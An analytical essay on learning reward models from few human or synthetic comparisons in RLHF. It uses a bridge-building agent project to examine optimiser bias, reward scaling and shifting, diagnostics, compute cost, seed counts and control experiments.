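The optimiser also affects the direction of the weight vector. Suppose that in the only comparison, the preferred episode leads by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent produces weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, produces roughly equal weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum margin under a limit on the largest single weight instead of the length of the vector. With some learning-rate schedules, it converges in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent.

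That proof assumes each step uses all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when each step uses only one example, the final direction can differ and depends on the dataset. Neither result covers the bridge project, which used NAdam, a variant of Adam, on batches of 32 comparisons. So even with a perfect teacher, two programs can fit the same answers and learn different trade-offs.

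It is also unclear whether the bridge answers were separable. In El Amrani's formulas, the teacher compares plain totals, but the reward model multiplies each successive reward by another factor of 0.9 before adding. For example, one episode might collapse on its first block and another on its third, after two blocks that don't narrow the gap. If every block makes one contact, their totals under Vallat's reward are −2.15 and −2.45, so the teacher prefers the first. With the discount, the same weights give −2.15 and −2.03, so the reward model ranks the second higher. If the code follows the formulas, the reward model gets some of the teacher's answers wrong even with the true weights.

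### Was the learning rate too small?

Some of the linear model's weights were also still changing when the run ended, which the learning rate may partly explain. Optimisers like NAdam usually change a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the "success" weight needed roughly 29,000 updates to rise from 0.51 to 3.44, and most of that increase came after round 10.

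El Amrani lists 1,000 "reward training episodes" per round. If each was a pass over 100 comparisons in batches of 32, the last ten rounds contained about 40,000 updates. On that assumption, the weight moved at nearly three-quarters of its maximum speed during those rounds, although the rescaling may have contributed. A second fit with ten times the learning rate would have tested whether the weight had converged, without any new comparisons.

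Such a calculation is impossible for the network, because its parameters all change together and small changes in them can greatly alter the output. The network's loss is not convex, so a flat training loss may also mean the optimiser is stuck on a plateau.

A network's held-out loss can rise while its held-out error rate is still falling, so a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network has trained for too long. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify photographs. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network's outputs grew as training continued, which made its wrong predictions more confident and increased the loss on each one, even though there were fewer of them. Soudry and colleagues advise using the held-out error rate to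 decide when to stop.

One way to check a reward model is to count how many held-out comparisons it ranks correctly, but this measure is coarse when there are few of them. A finer test of convergence needs no human judgments. You record which episode the model prefers in each of 500 unjudged pairs, train for twice as many steps, and count how many preferences have changed. If 60 have changed, the model is still changing, but if only two or three have, more steps are unlikely to help, regardless of whether the loss is still falling.

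### Episodes that change as the agent improves

Each round of RLHF compares episodes from a new policy, so a model that has converged on the current comparisons may be wrong about the next ones. The bridge task is an extreme case because so much depends on whether an episode succeeds. If a fraction $p$ of episodes succeed, a random pair contains exactly one success with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Episodes that succeed | Pairs with exactly one success, out of 100 |
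|---|---|
| 2% | 4 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 95% | 10 |
| 99% | 2 |

A buffer of 100 comparisons therefore contains very little information about the value of success early in training, and again late in training. The bridge project collected about 20 comparisons per round, so its buffer held roughly the latest five rounds. Once the agent succeeds nearly every time, most of the comparisons that trained the model to score success highly have dropped out of the buffer.

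This may be worse for a network than for a linear model. In a linear model, a comparison doesn't change a feature's weight, apart from any rescaling, if both episodes have the same value for that feature. The model therefore keeps what it learned about collapses even after they disappear from the buffer. In a network, every update changes parameters that also affect the scores of old episodes, so fitting the latest comparisons can undo what it learned from earlier ones. This is only a hypothesis about the bridge network. El Amrani did not vary the buffer length, although refitting the network on all 400 answers would have been a simple test.

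On Atari games, Christiano and colleagues also fitted the reward model only to recent answers, the latest 3,000 of 5,500 comparisons, so that new ones got enough weight. Each time the number of time steps doubled, they cut the rate at which they asked for comparisons by about half. On these games, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes through the first comparisons before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model. El Amrani's loop, by contrast, begins by training the policy on a reward model with random parameters.

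The agent's memory can become outdated too. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in the bridge project, learns repeatedly from stored steps, each saved with the reward it received at the time. When the reward model changes, these stored rewards no longer match it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) recalculate them after every refit. El Amrani doesn't mention doing this, and the bridge agent could store a million steps.

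### The scale of the reward

Comparisons between episodes give little information about how large the rewards should be, but the size of the rewards can affect the agent's behaviour. Soft actor-critic maximises the reward plus a bonus $\alpha H$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy (how random its choices are) and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If an episode lasts one step, the best policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$.

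Under Vallat's reward, a block earns 0.25 if it narrows the gap and makes one contact, and −0.15 if it makes a contact without narrowing the gap. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an agent choosing between two such blocks picks the better one with probability $\sigma(0.4/0.2)$, or 88%. If the learned reward ranks everything correctly but is four times too small, that probability drops to 62%, and the probability of getting ten such choices right in a row drops from 28% to less than 1%.

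The bridge agent adjusted $\alpha$ during training. Vallat and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm that adjusts $\alpha$ to hold the policy's randomness at a target level, and El Amrani's settings list a target entropy of 0.5. If $\alpha$ has time to adapt, rescaling the reward no longer changes the final policy, but adapting can be slow. The learning rate for $\alpha$ was 0.001. If the program applies it to the logarithm of $\alpha$, as is common, a tenfold change takes about 2,300 updates.

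The settings also include a lower bound of −2 on $V$, the agent's estimate of the future reward from a state. This suits Vallat's reward, in which an immediate collapse carries a penalty of about 2. El Amrani describes normalisation only for the linear model, so the CNN's rewards could have been any size. If they averaged −1 per block, many estimates would lie below −2. If the program then replaced all of those estimates with −2, a bad position and a terrible one would have the same estimate. Printing the range of the CNN's rewards would show whether this happened.

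### A constant added to every step

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the difference between two episodes by

$$c\,(T_A - T_B),$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are their lengths. For clips of equal length this is zero, so the comparisons can't determine the constant and the designer can choose it freely. When whole episodes differ in length, the constant matters. In the bridge task, adding 1 per step would turn the −0.15 for a block that doesn't narrow the gap into 0.85, and the agent would benefit from delaying the final block for as long as possible. A large enough negative constant would make it best to collapse at once.

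Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to have zero mean, which was safe because they had removed all episodes of variable length. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued with a penalty instead of ending. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal that a life or a game was over. They removed variable-length episodes because an early ending reveals information about the task, but doing so also meant that adding a constant to the reward at every step couldn't encourage the agent to stop early or late. McKinney and colleagues also normalise their rewards and note that this doesn't change which policy is best, but that is true only if the agent can't control the length of its episodes.

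A bridge episode ends when the agent succeeds or fails, so rescaling the reward without shifting it is safer. If a shift is unavoidable, every episode should be padded to the same length with empty steps that receive the same constant.

### Centring the six weights

El Amrani shifted the linear model's weights to have zero mean, citing Christiano and colleagues, who had centred the rewards instead. Centring the rewards subtracts the same amount from every step, but centring the weights subtracts the mean weight multiplied by the sum of the features, which differs from step to step. Vallat's weights have a mean of 0.54, so centring them lowers the reward by 1.62 for a block that narrows the gap and makes one contact (a feature sum of 3), but by only 1.08 for a block that makes one contact without narrowing the gap (a feature sum of 2).

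| | Vallat's weights | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Block that narrows the gap | 0.25 | −1.37 |
| Block that does not narrow the gap | −0.15 | −1.23 |
| Collapse on the first block | −2.15 | −3.77 |
| Bridge of five blocks | 6.30 | −2.88 |
| Bridge of six blocks | 6.55 | −4.25 |

In this table, every block makes one contact, except the last block of a bridge, which makes two. Every block of a bridge narrows the gap. After centring, narrowing the gap is worse than not narrowing it. Collapsing at once is also better than finishing a six-block bridge, with or without the agent's discount factor of 0.9. An agent trained on the centred version of Vallat's reward would learn to give up on any gap that takes six blocks to cross.

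The learned weights avoid this problem, even though they also have zero mean. They give a six-block bridge of this kind a reward of 1.58 and an immediate collapse a reward of −3.82.

Every bridge episode ends in success or failure unless it uses up its 15 blocks. Adding the same number to the success and failure weights therefore changes every finished episode's score by the same amount and leaves comparisons between them unchanged. Subtracting 1.625 from both weights in Vallat's model makes the full set −0.2, 0.4, 3.375, −3.625, 0.05 and 0. These have zero mean and rank all finished episodes exactly as Vallat's do. A model whose weights must average zero can still fit the teacher perfectly by moving towards these values.

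If El Amrani centred the weights during training, this is a better target than the centred weights in the project's table. With this target, the correct weight for "closer" is 0.4, not −0.14, so the learned value of 0.74 has the right sign. The cosine similarity stays at 0.97 for the model that learned from random queries, but rises from 0.94 to 0.99 for the one that learned from disagreement queries. The disagreement model now looks slightly better, but one run of each isn't enough to tell whether it is.

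El Amrani may have rescaled the weights during training and subtracted the mean only for the table. The stated length of 5.40 is that of Vallat's weights before centring, and the printed weights of the random-query model have a length of 4.59. If the mean was subtracted only for the table, the agent trained on a different reward from the printed one, and that reward can't be calculated exactly from the printed weights.

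### Signs and causes

Three measurements are enough to tell most possible faults apart: accuracy on the comparisons used for fitting, accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the agent's performance.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low training accuracy | Too few gradient steps, or too small a learning rate | Try to fit 20 comparisons perfectly, then raise the learning rate tenfold |
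| High training accuracy, low held-out accuracy | Too few comparisons for this model | Refit on a quarter, half and all of the answers, and see whether held-out accuracy is still rising |
| Rising held-out loss, steady held-out accuracy | Growing outputs, with more confident mistakes | Go by accuracy, or add a penalty on large weights |
| High held-out accuracy, and an agent that acts almost at random | Rewards too small for the entropy bonus | Multiply the rewards by ten and retrain the agent |
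| High held-out accuracy, and an agent that ends episodes very early or very late | A harmful constant per step | Plot episode length during training, and compare the learned totals of short and long episodes |
| High held-out accuracy, and an agent that earns high learned reward for bad behaviour | Exploitation of the reward model's errors | Have a person compare the agent's latest episodes with good ones |

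Whether a model's accuracy is low depends on how consistent the person's answers are. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and most pairs are close, even the true reward may predict only about two-thirds of them. Showing the person some of the pairs twice gives an estimate of the ceiling. Someone who repeats the same answer 90% of the time is probably making random mistakes in about 5% of answers, so no model should be expected to exceed 95%. A linear model can also have low training accuracy because a feature is missing. A network with over 100,000 parameters should be able to fit 20 comparisons unless two of them contradict each other. If it can't, the fault is probably in the code or the optimiser settings.

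Holding out 80 of 400 comparisons gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, so measured accuracies of 76% and 84% could easily come from equally good models. Five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn, reduces the standard error to about 2 points. No episode should appear in both the training and the held-out comparisons, since the model may have overfit to it.

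Each new batch of answers in the loop can be used to test the current model before refitting, without extra comparisons. The test checks the model's predictions for the new pairs against the answers. This measures accuracy on the latest policy's episodes, where the agent is most likely to exploit errors. If the model ranks 95% of old pairs correctly but 60% of new ones, it needs newer comparisons, and more gradient steps on the old ones won't help.

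When an agent fails, it also helps to score a known good episode with the reward model. In the bridge project, this could be any episode in which the agent trained on the linear reward built a bridge. If the CNN gives that episode a lower total reward than its own agent's failed episodes, the reward model is at fault. If the total is higher, the agent failed to find behaviour that the model would have rewarded, and the next things to check are the scale of the reward and the agent's exploration. This test takes seconds and would have considerably narrowed down the cause of the CNN's failure.

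### Similar accuracy, different policies

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained neural reward models on a few human comparisons in a simulated maze. The maze is a square of side 1, and the agent moves around walls towards a goal in steps of 0.02. They generated 100 random walks of 20 steps each, and a person compared 200 pairs of these walks.

With the first 100 comparisons, the network overfitted. It gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, so the agent moved down. Ward and colleagues then used their own method to generate more comparisons from the same human answers. The method groups walks that stay close to each other at every step, finds which of two groups wins more of the human comparisons, and applies that result to other pairs from the two groups. This produced 4,115 comparisons.

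| Comparisons used for fitting | Accuracy on test comparisons | Agent's distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human answers | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| The same 100, extended to 4,115 | 84.7% | 0.63 |
| 200 human answers | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| The same 200, extended to 4,115 | 89.3% | 0.50 |

Each distance is an average over three agents after ten minutes of training. An agent trained on the true reward reached a distance of 0.65. Distance is an imperfect measure because the way through the maze sometimes leads away from the goal.

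The two models fitted to 200 answers were almost equally accurate on the test comparisons, but their agents ended up in very different places. This is probably because a 20-step random walk can travel at most 0.4, so comparing such walks gives little information about how the rewards combine along a whole route. Held-out accuracy measures a reward model only on episodes like those in the test, and a trained agent produces different episodes.

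The experiment is small, and the method did not always help. When Ward and colleagues repeated the whole loop for 15 minutes, with new episodes in each round, the version that extended the answers did worse than the one that did not. They did not test a linear model, so the overfitting shows only that 100 comparisons were too few for this network on this task.

### Training a second agent from scratch

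An agent trained alongside a reward model can make that model look better than it is. The agent learns from a series of reward models, each corrected using comparisons of the agent's recent episodes, so its good behavior at the end may be partly due to earlier versions of the model. McKinney and colleagues tested this by freezing the final reward model and training a new, randomly initialized agent on it.

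In their main task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards. The true reward, which the researchers call essentially linear, combines forward speed with a penalty on large actions. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a synthetic teacher answered 2,000 comparisons, sampling each answer from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million time steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

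Training the first agent for longer improved its performance but worsened that of the new agents. The first agent soon behaved well, so with longer training most of the comparisons were between good episodes. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to these episodes and gave poor guidance to a new agent, whose early episodes are very different. This supports the idea that a narrow set of comparisons can harm a network even when the true reward is simple. It doesn't show that a linear model would have done better, since they didn't train one.

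In a second task, an agent on a grid of 20 by 20 cells earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so few comparisons covered it, and a single network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some of the new agents pursued these rewards and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent, because the networks rarely gave accidental high rewards in the same places. In a simpler grid task, though, training the first agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones.

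El Amrani's final test also trained a new agent on each finished reward model, and the linear models passed. The CNN failed, but El Amrani does not report how well the policy trained alongside it performed. If that policy was building bridges, the CNN had learned something useful and failed only at training an agent from scratch, and an ensemble or a longer buffer might have fixed this. If that policy never built a bridge either, the comparisons contained almost no successes, and neither a larger learning rate nor more passes through the data could have taught the network how much to reward a finished bridge.

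## The cost of a deep reward model in the loop, and of a fair comparison

Most of the checks that would explain the CNN's failure need further runs, and one run of El Amrani's CNN took more than five days. A reward model's run time therefore also limits how much researchers can find out about it.

### Where the time goes

If the RLHF loop has $K$ rounds, one run takes

$$T = K\,\big(t_{\text{policy}} + t_{\text{episodes}} + t_{\text{labels}} + t_{\text{fit}}\big).$$

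The four terms are the average times per round for training the policy, generating episodes to compare, waiting for the answers, and refitting the reward model.

The choice of reward model affects $t_{\text{fit}}$ most directly. It also affects $t_{\text{policy}}$, because the reward model scores every step the agent takes during training. If the program chooses its queries by disagreement, the reward models must also score the candidate episodes.

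A linear model adds almost nothing to either term. With summed features, fitting 100 comparisons uses a table of 100 rows and six columns. Scoring a block takes six multiplications once the features are known. In the bridge task, the simulator has to check for collapses anyway, so computing the features takes little extra work. In other tasks, a feature that needs its own simulation could take more computation than a small network.

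Scoring the agent's steps took at most 300,000 evaluations of the CNN, because the agent trained for 1,000 episodes in each of 20 rounds, with at most 15 blocks per episode. Fitting the CNN took far more if each of the 1,000 "reward training episodes" per round was one pass over 100 comparisons. Such a pass covers 200 episodes, or up to 3,000 grids, so the 20 refits would have taken up to 60 million evaluations, each also requiring a gradient calculation.

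Two changes would make scoring more important. Recalculating all the stored rewards after every refit, as McKinney and colleagues do, would add up to 3.2 million evaluations over the 20 rounds. A longer task would also require more evaluations, because the agent takes many more steps. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, scoring 50 million steps with an ensemble of three networks took 150 million evaluations.

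### 61, 85 and 128 hours

El Amrani gives the total time for three versions of the loop, all with a synthetic teacher, so $t_{\text{labels}}$ was practically zero.

| Reward model | Total time | Hours | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random queries | 2 days 13 hours | 61 | 3.1 |
| Three linear models, disagreement queries | 3 days 13 hours | 85 | 4.3 |
| CNN, random queries | 5 days 8 hours | 128 | 6.4 |

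The CNN added about 67 hours to a loop that already took 61. The run with the CNN took only about twice as long as the linear one, because both also had to train a deep policy.

The totals don't show how the 67 hours divide between fitting the CNN and scoring the agent's steps. They also depend on how the agents behaved. An agent that keeps failing early places fewer blocks, so the simulator does less work. If the CNN's agent failed throughout the run, its policy training was probably quicker than the linear model's, in which case the CNN itself took more than 67 hours.

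Some of the running time seems to be due to the software. The disagreement run took 24 hours longer than the plain linear run but needed only 800 more episodes, which would take about 2.4 hours at the linear run's average speed. That leaves almost 11 hours for each of the two additional linear models, which should take seconds per round to fit if the program has already summed the features. The program may have recalculated them at every update, or the computer may have been busy with other work.

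The CNN's fitting time also looks too long for such a small network. If the 67 hours went on 80,000 updates, each update took about 3 seconds. The program may have sent grids to the GPU (graphics processor) one at a time. A batch of 32 comparisons would then need up to 960 calls, which would take about 3 seconds at 3 milliseconds per call. Sending all the grids together would probably be many times faster. This explanation is a guess, but timing each of the four terms separately would quickly confirm or refute it, and is worth doing before rejecting a network as too slow.

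### Waiting for a person

With a human teacher, the loop stops at the end of every round until the teacher answers. El Amrani calls this impractical because, with a CNN, a person might have to be available continuously for days.

Answering takes little time. The people who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and at that speed 400 comparisons take 20 to 33 minutes. Comparing whole bridges may take somewhat longer. But the bridge loop spreads the comparisons over 20 rounds, three hours apart in the linear run and six in the CNN run. If a person answers only between 9 am and 5 pm, the linear run completes three rounds a day and finishes on the seventh working day, while the CNN run completes two and finishes on the eleventh.

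*Residual Reward Models* uses the same number of comparisons on almost the same schedule. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window, with 20 comparisons after every 10,000 steps until they had answered 400. This is practical if the simulator is fast enough for a round to take minutes. (The interface also displayed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the answers may not have been purely the volunteers' own.)

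El Amrani suggests letting people answer on a smartphone, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove it at night. A more thorough solution is asynchronous labelling, in which the agent keeps training while it waits for answers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this so important in practice that they made it a criterion for inclusion in their survey.

A drawback of asynchronous labelling is that the agent trains for longer on an outdated reward model. If no one answers for 16 hours overnight, the bridge agent could complete about five rounds' worth of training on the same reward and learn to exploit its errors. Answers can also arrive in bursts. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. They suggest that people's uneven pace may be one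 reason, since it concentrates comparisons on a few stages of the agent's behaviour. A simple precaution is to limit how many steps the agent may take per answer received, and pause it when it reaches the limit.

Human answers can also be cheap compared with computing. In the same study, 2017 prices were about 96 cents for an hour of computing and 0.7 cents for a comparison. At those prices, the CNN's extra 67 hours would cost 64 dollars, enough to buy almost 9,000 comparisons. If money is what limits the budget to 400 comparisons, it makes more sense to spend less on computing and ask more questions. These prices are irrelevant if only one expert can judge the episodes and has an hour to spare.

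### Fewer rounds and warm starts

Using fewer rounds with more comparisons in each also reduces the waiting. With five rounds of 80 comparisons and 4,000 training episodes each, the person is needed only five times. If the number of gradient steps per refit stays the same, the CNN's extra time also falls from 67 hours to about 17. But the agent trains four times as long on each version of the reward model before anyone can correct it.

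Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have a principled rule for when to ask. Their second algorithm collects pairs of episodes until the determinant of a matrix like $\Sigma$, which measures how much information the pairs could provide, has grown by a chosen factor $1+C$. It then asks for answers and refits. With $C = 1$ and six features, doubling the length of a long run adds at most about six batches of questions, because the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. But the bound on the agent's total loss of reward during learning grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, or 1.41. The method reduces interruptions but not computing, since it still trains a policy in every iteration. It also applies only to linear rewards, because the determinant is calculated from the features.

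A warm start saves computing instead. Each refit continues from the previous parameters, so it needs fewer gradient steps than a fit from random weights. If the CNN needed only 100 passes per round instead of 1,000, its extra time would fall to about 7 hours. However, early comparisons may have a lasting influence, and a network that has settled on a poor solution may stay near it. Fitting the network once from scratch on all the answers at the end of the run can check for this and takes little computing.

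The policy can also have a warm start, as it does in most RLHF loops. An agent that has become confident under one reward model may explore too little when the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the bonus for random behaviour in their robot experiments, and left the learning algorithm's other settings at their usual values.

### How many runs a claim needs

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and each new seed gives an independent run. Five seeds of both bridge models would take

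$$5\times(61+128) = 945 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or 39 days on the project's single GPU. This doesn't include the new agents for the final test, which each trained for as many episodes as the whole loop. If each of these agents takes about as long as a linear run, ten of them add another 610 hours, for a total of 65 days.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". A single failure of the CNN is compatible with a 95% success rate, which would produce a failure in one run out of 20. At the same 5% threshold, five failures in five runs would rule out a success rate above 45%.

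Five seeds per model would be enough to confirm a difference as large as the one El Amrani reports. If all five linear runs succeeded and all five CNN runs failed, a split this clean would have a probability of 2 in 252, or 0.8%, by chance. With four runs of each, the probability would be 2.9%.

Smaller differences need many more runs. For two groups of independent runs, the usual formula for the number of seeds per group is

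$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between its own runs. At that level, a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per group, 3 points take 44, and 2 points take 99.

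Using the same seeds for both models can reduce these numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that two alternatives sharing a seed often have similar luck, which cancels when we compare them seed by seed. The benefit might be small in the full bridge loop, because the two agents would soon follow different rewards and build different structures.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, calculated how many paired seeds are needed to compare two agents in a small grid world. No one has measured how much the bridge runs vary, so the costs below assume they vary as much as the grid-world runs.

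| True difference in success rate | Paired seeds | GPU-hours, without final agents | Days on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 567 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 2,079 | 87 |
| 5 points | 43 | 8,127 | 339 |

These figures are for an average success rate. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run passed a threshold for having "acquired" the task, and found that 76% of the variation in this pass/fail result was noise from the test episodes. Detecting a 10-point difference in such results would take 93 seeds instead of 11. For the bridge, it would therefore be better to report the success rate with randomly sampled actions than the 0% or 100% that comes from always taking the most likely action.

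Guidance on how many seeds to run varies. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must obey safety constraints, found that the average width of its confidence intervals fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and that more seeds narrowed them little on most tasks. On two tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs did not. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, say that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed.

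Their example is a standard deep learning agent that fails badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the agent looks better and more reliable than it is. A common remedy for unusual runs is the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it and cites a 2021 finding that comparing plain averages of five runs per game on an Atari benchmark produced false positives more than half the time. But Patterson and colleagues warn that the interquartile mean can hide the failures a user needs to know about. With only a few runs of each reward model, it is easy to print every result.

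### A cheaper test on fixed comparisons

Training policies would take up most of the 945 hours, but the question about comparisons concerns the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate a reward model in isolation as one advantage of learning it separately from the policy. For a fair test, both reward models can therefore be fitted to the same set of comparisons.

1. Train one agent on Vallat's reward and save its episodes from every stage of training. This data favours neither reward model, whereas episodes from a linear run would come from behaviour that the linear model had encouraged.
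2. Draw 1,600 pairs for fitting and 1,000 for testing, with no episode in both sets. Include early failures, finished bridges, and pairs with one of each. A synthetic teacher answers them all.
3. Fit both models to 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,600 comparisons. For the four smaller sizes, repeat with ten different samples, giving both models the same ones. At 1,600, repeat with ten different sets of starting weights.
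4. Try the same number of settings for each model, for example 12 combinations of learning rate and penalty. Choose between them using only the comparisons in that sample, because someone with 50 answers can't use another 1,000 for tuning.
5. Measure accuracy on the 1,000 test pairs, separately for pairs with no success, one success and two successes.
6. Train agents on a few selected fits.

Equal tuning matters because a poor setting can make an architecture look worse than it is. When Reveron-Fonseca tuned one of the networks, its average learning score was 0.62 at the best of three learning rates and 0.12 at the worst. El Amrani lists only one learning rate for the bridge CNN.

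The separate test set prevents a different error, which Patterson and colleagues call maximization bias. Suppose 12 settings are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and we measure each on its own 80 comparisons. The one that scores highest will look about 7 points better than it is, by luck. A model with more settings to try would benefit more. Testing the chosen setting on new comparisons with new starting weights removes this advantage.

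Splitting the accuracy by type of pair is useful because a model can score well overall just by recognising finished bridges. Accuracy on pairs with no success or two successes shows whether the model has also learned the smaller rewards that guide the agent on wide gaps.

For the last step, we could choose the fit with median accuracy for each model at 400 and 1,600 comparisons, and train three agents on each. El Amrani's CNN agent failed even on the narrowest gaps, so a short run of 2,000 episodes on gaps of one to three triangles should reveal a similar failure. We could also train three more agents on Vallat's reward to check that 2,000 episodes are enough.

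If the CNN's extra 67 hours all went on its 20 refits, each refit took about 3.4 hours. At that speed, and with the same number of gradient steps per fit, the whole test would cost roughly this much:

| Part of the test | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One agent trained on Vallat's reward | 61 |
| 60 CNN fits for tuning | 201 |
| 50 final CNN fits | 168 |
| 15 short agent runs | 92 |
| Total | 522 |

The linear fits would take minutes. The total is about a third of the 1,555 hours for five full runs of each model with their final agents. Most of it is CNN fitting, which better software could probably speed up considerably.

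If the CNN's accuracy is well below the linear model's at 400 comparisons but close to it at 1,600, the bridge project probably had too few comparisons for the network. If the CNN levels off at a low accuracy, more comparisons of the same kind won't help, and the cause is more likely to be the inputs or the fitting. If the two models are equally accurate at 400, the failure came from a part of the loop that this test leaves out, such as the scale of the reward, the short buffer or the episodes that the CNN's own agent produced.

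The test does not measure how well each model would collect useful comparisons for itself. The linear model also has no approximation error when the synthetic teacher uses the six features. A second set of comparisons, answered by a person, would remove this advantage. At 5 seconds each, a person could answer 2,600 comparisons in under four hours, with no waiting between rounds.

### Control runs

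The learning curves can show that the CNN does worse, but not why. Reveron-Fonseca's study shows how control runs can change the explanation. In a task where the agent could see only part of its surroundings, an agent with a memory beat a smaller one without by 25 percentage points. This could mean that the agent needed to remember what it had seen, or that it used the memory as a clock, since episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time.

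Reveron-Fonseca therefore added one change at a time, in longer runs on new maps, where the gap was 34 points. Making the memoryless network as large as the other one accounted for 9% of the gap. Giving it the current time step as an input accounted for 78%, so most of what had looked like a weakness of the architecture came from one missing input. The remaining 13% was left for anything else the memory did.

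The bridge project needs similar controls. The one requiring the least work, because it needs no new fit, is to train new agents on the existing CNN's outputs, multiplied by a constant so that they vary as much as Vallat's reward over the same saved steps. If the new agents build bridges, the CNN had learned a usable reward and its scale was the problem. If they still fail, the scale alone does not explain the failure.

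The CNN can also be fitted directly to the true reward, by training it to predict the value that Vallat's function gives for each saved block. This tests whether the network can extract the reward from the grid, without the limits of learning from comparisons. If it can't, even with tens of thousands of blocks, the cause is the inputs, the architecture, the optimiser or an error in the code. El Amrani describes the CNN's output as the reward for a configuration of the environment, but does not specify whether this is the grid before or after the new block is placed. If it is the grid before, the network has no information about the action and cannot learn whether a block will cause a collapse.

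If the CNN does predict the true reward well on new episodes, a second version can narrow down the cause by training the network on the total rewards of only the 800 episodes in 400 comparisons. If it succeeds with these totals but not with the comparisons, that would mean one-bit answers carry too little information. If it fails with both, that would mean 800 episodes are too few for this network even with exact scores. The totals should be rescaled first. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that reward models learned much better from comparisons than from true totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size.

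A third control is a small network on the six features. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it has 4,673 parameters, far more than the number of comparisons. If it nearly matches the linear model at 400 comparisons, the CNN's main difficulty was probably learning from the picture. If it does much worse, the more likely cause is flexibility or the fitting procedure.

The fourth control keeps the picture as input but makes the reward model much less flexible. It freezes the encoder of the agent trained on Vallat's reward, which has already learned to extract features from the grid, and uses the comparisons to fit only a linear layer on the encoder's last 64 outputs. If this works, the original CNN had too little information to train its own encoder. With 64 features and 400 comparisons, even a good encoder would give a less accurate reward than the six features, so the fit needs a penalty on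 large weights.

If the frozen encoder fails, it may have discarded information that the agent didn't need. A linear probe can check for this by trying to predict "success" and "failure" from the 64 outputs. The probe should also be run on an untrained encoder for comparison. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, a probe predicted the time step from the agent's memory with an $R^2$ of 0.52 before any training and 0.84 afterwards, so the second figure alone would have overstated how much the network had learned.

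The closest equivalent of Reveron-Fonseca's clock is to add two inputs, "success" and "failure", to the original CNN and change nothing else. If the CNN's accuracy then rises nearly to the linear model's, most of the gap between them in the bridge experiment came from those two inputs, which only the linear model received.

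## Making a neural reward model work with few comparisons

Some of the control runs for the bridge network, such as the one with a frozen encoder, could also serve as remedies, because they reduce what the network has to learn from 400 comparisons. Researchers have tried several methods of this kind on robots and language models. The most drastic fix the features in advance, while others keep the whole network trainable but limit how closely it can fit a few answers.

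### Features learned from what people try out

A designer who can't write down the right features may be able to learn them from data that people produce anyway. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) used this approach for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps people find things in a room. Twenty-five participants designed signals for the robot, such as one announcing that it had found an item. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. The interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and participants tried the promising ones on the robot, an average of about 73 each.

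Each set of options therefore splits into clips that a participant tried and clips that the participant ignored. The method, called CLEA, uses this split to train an encoder, a network that turns a clip into a list of features. It draws two clips $A$ and $P$ from one group and a third clip $N$ from the other, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

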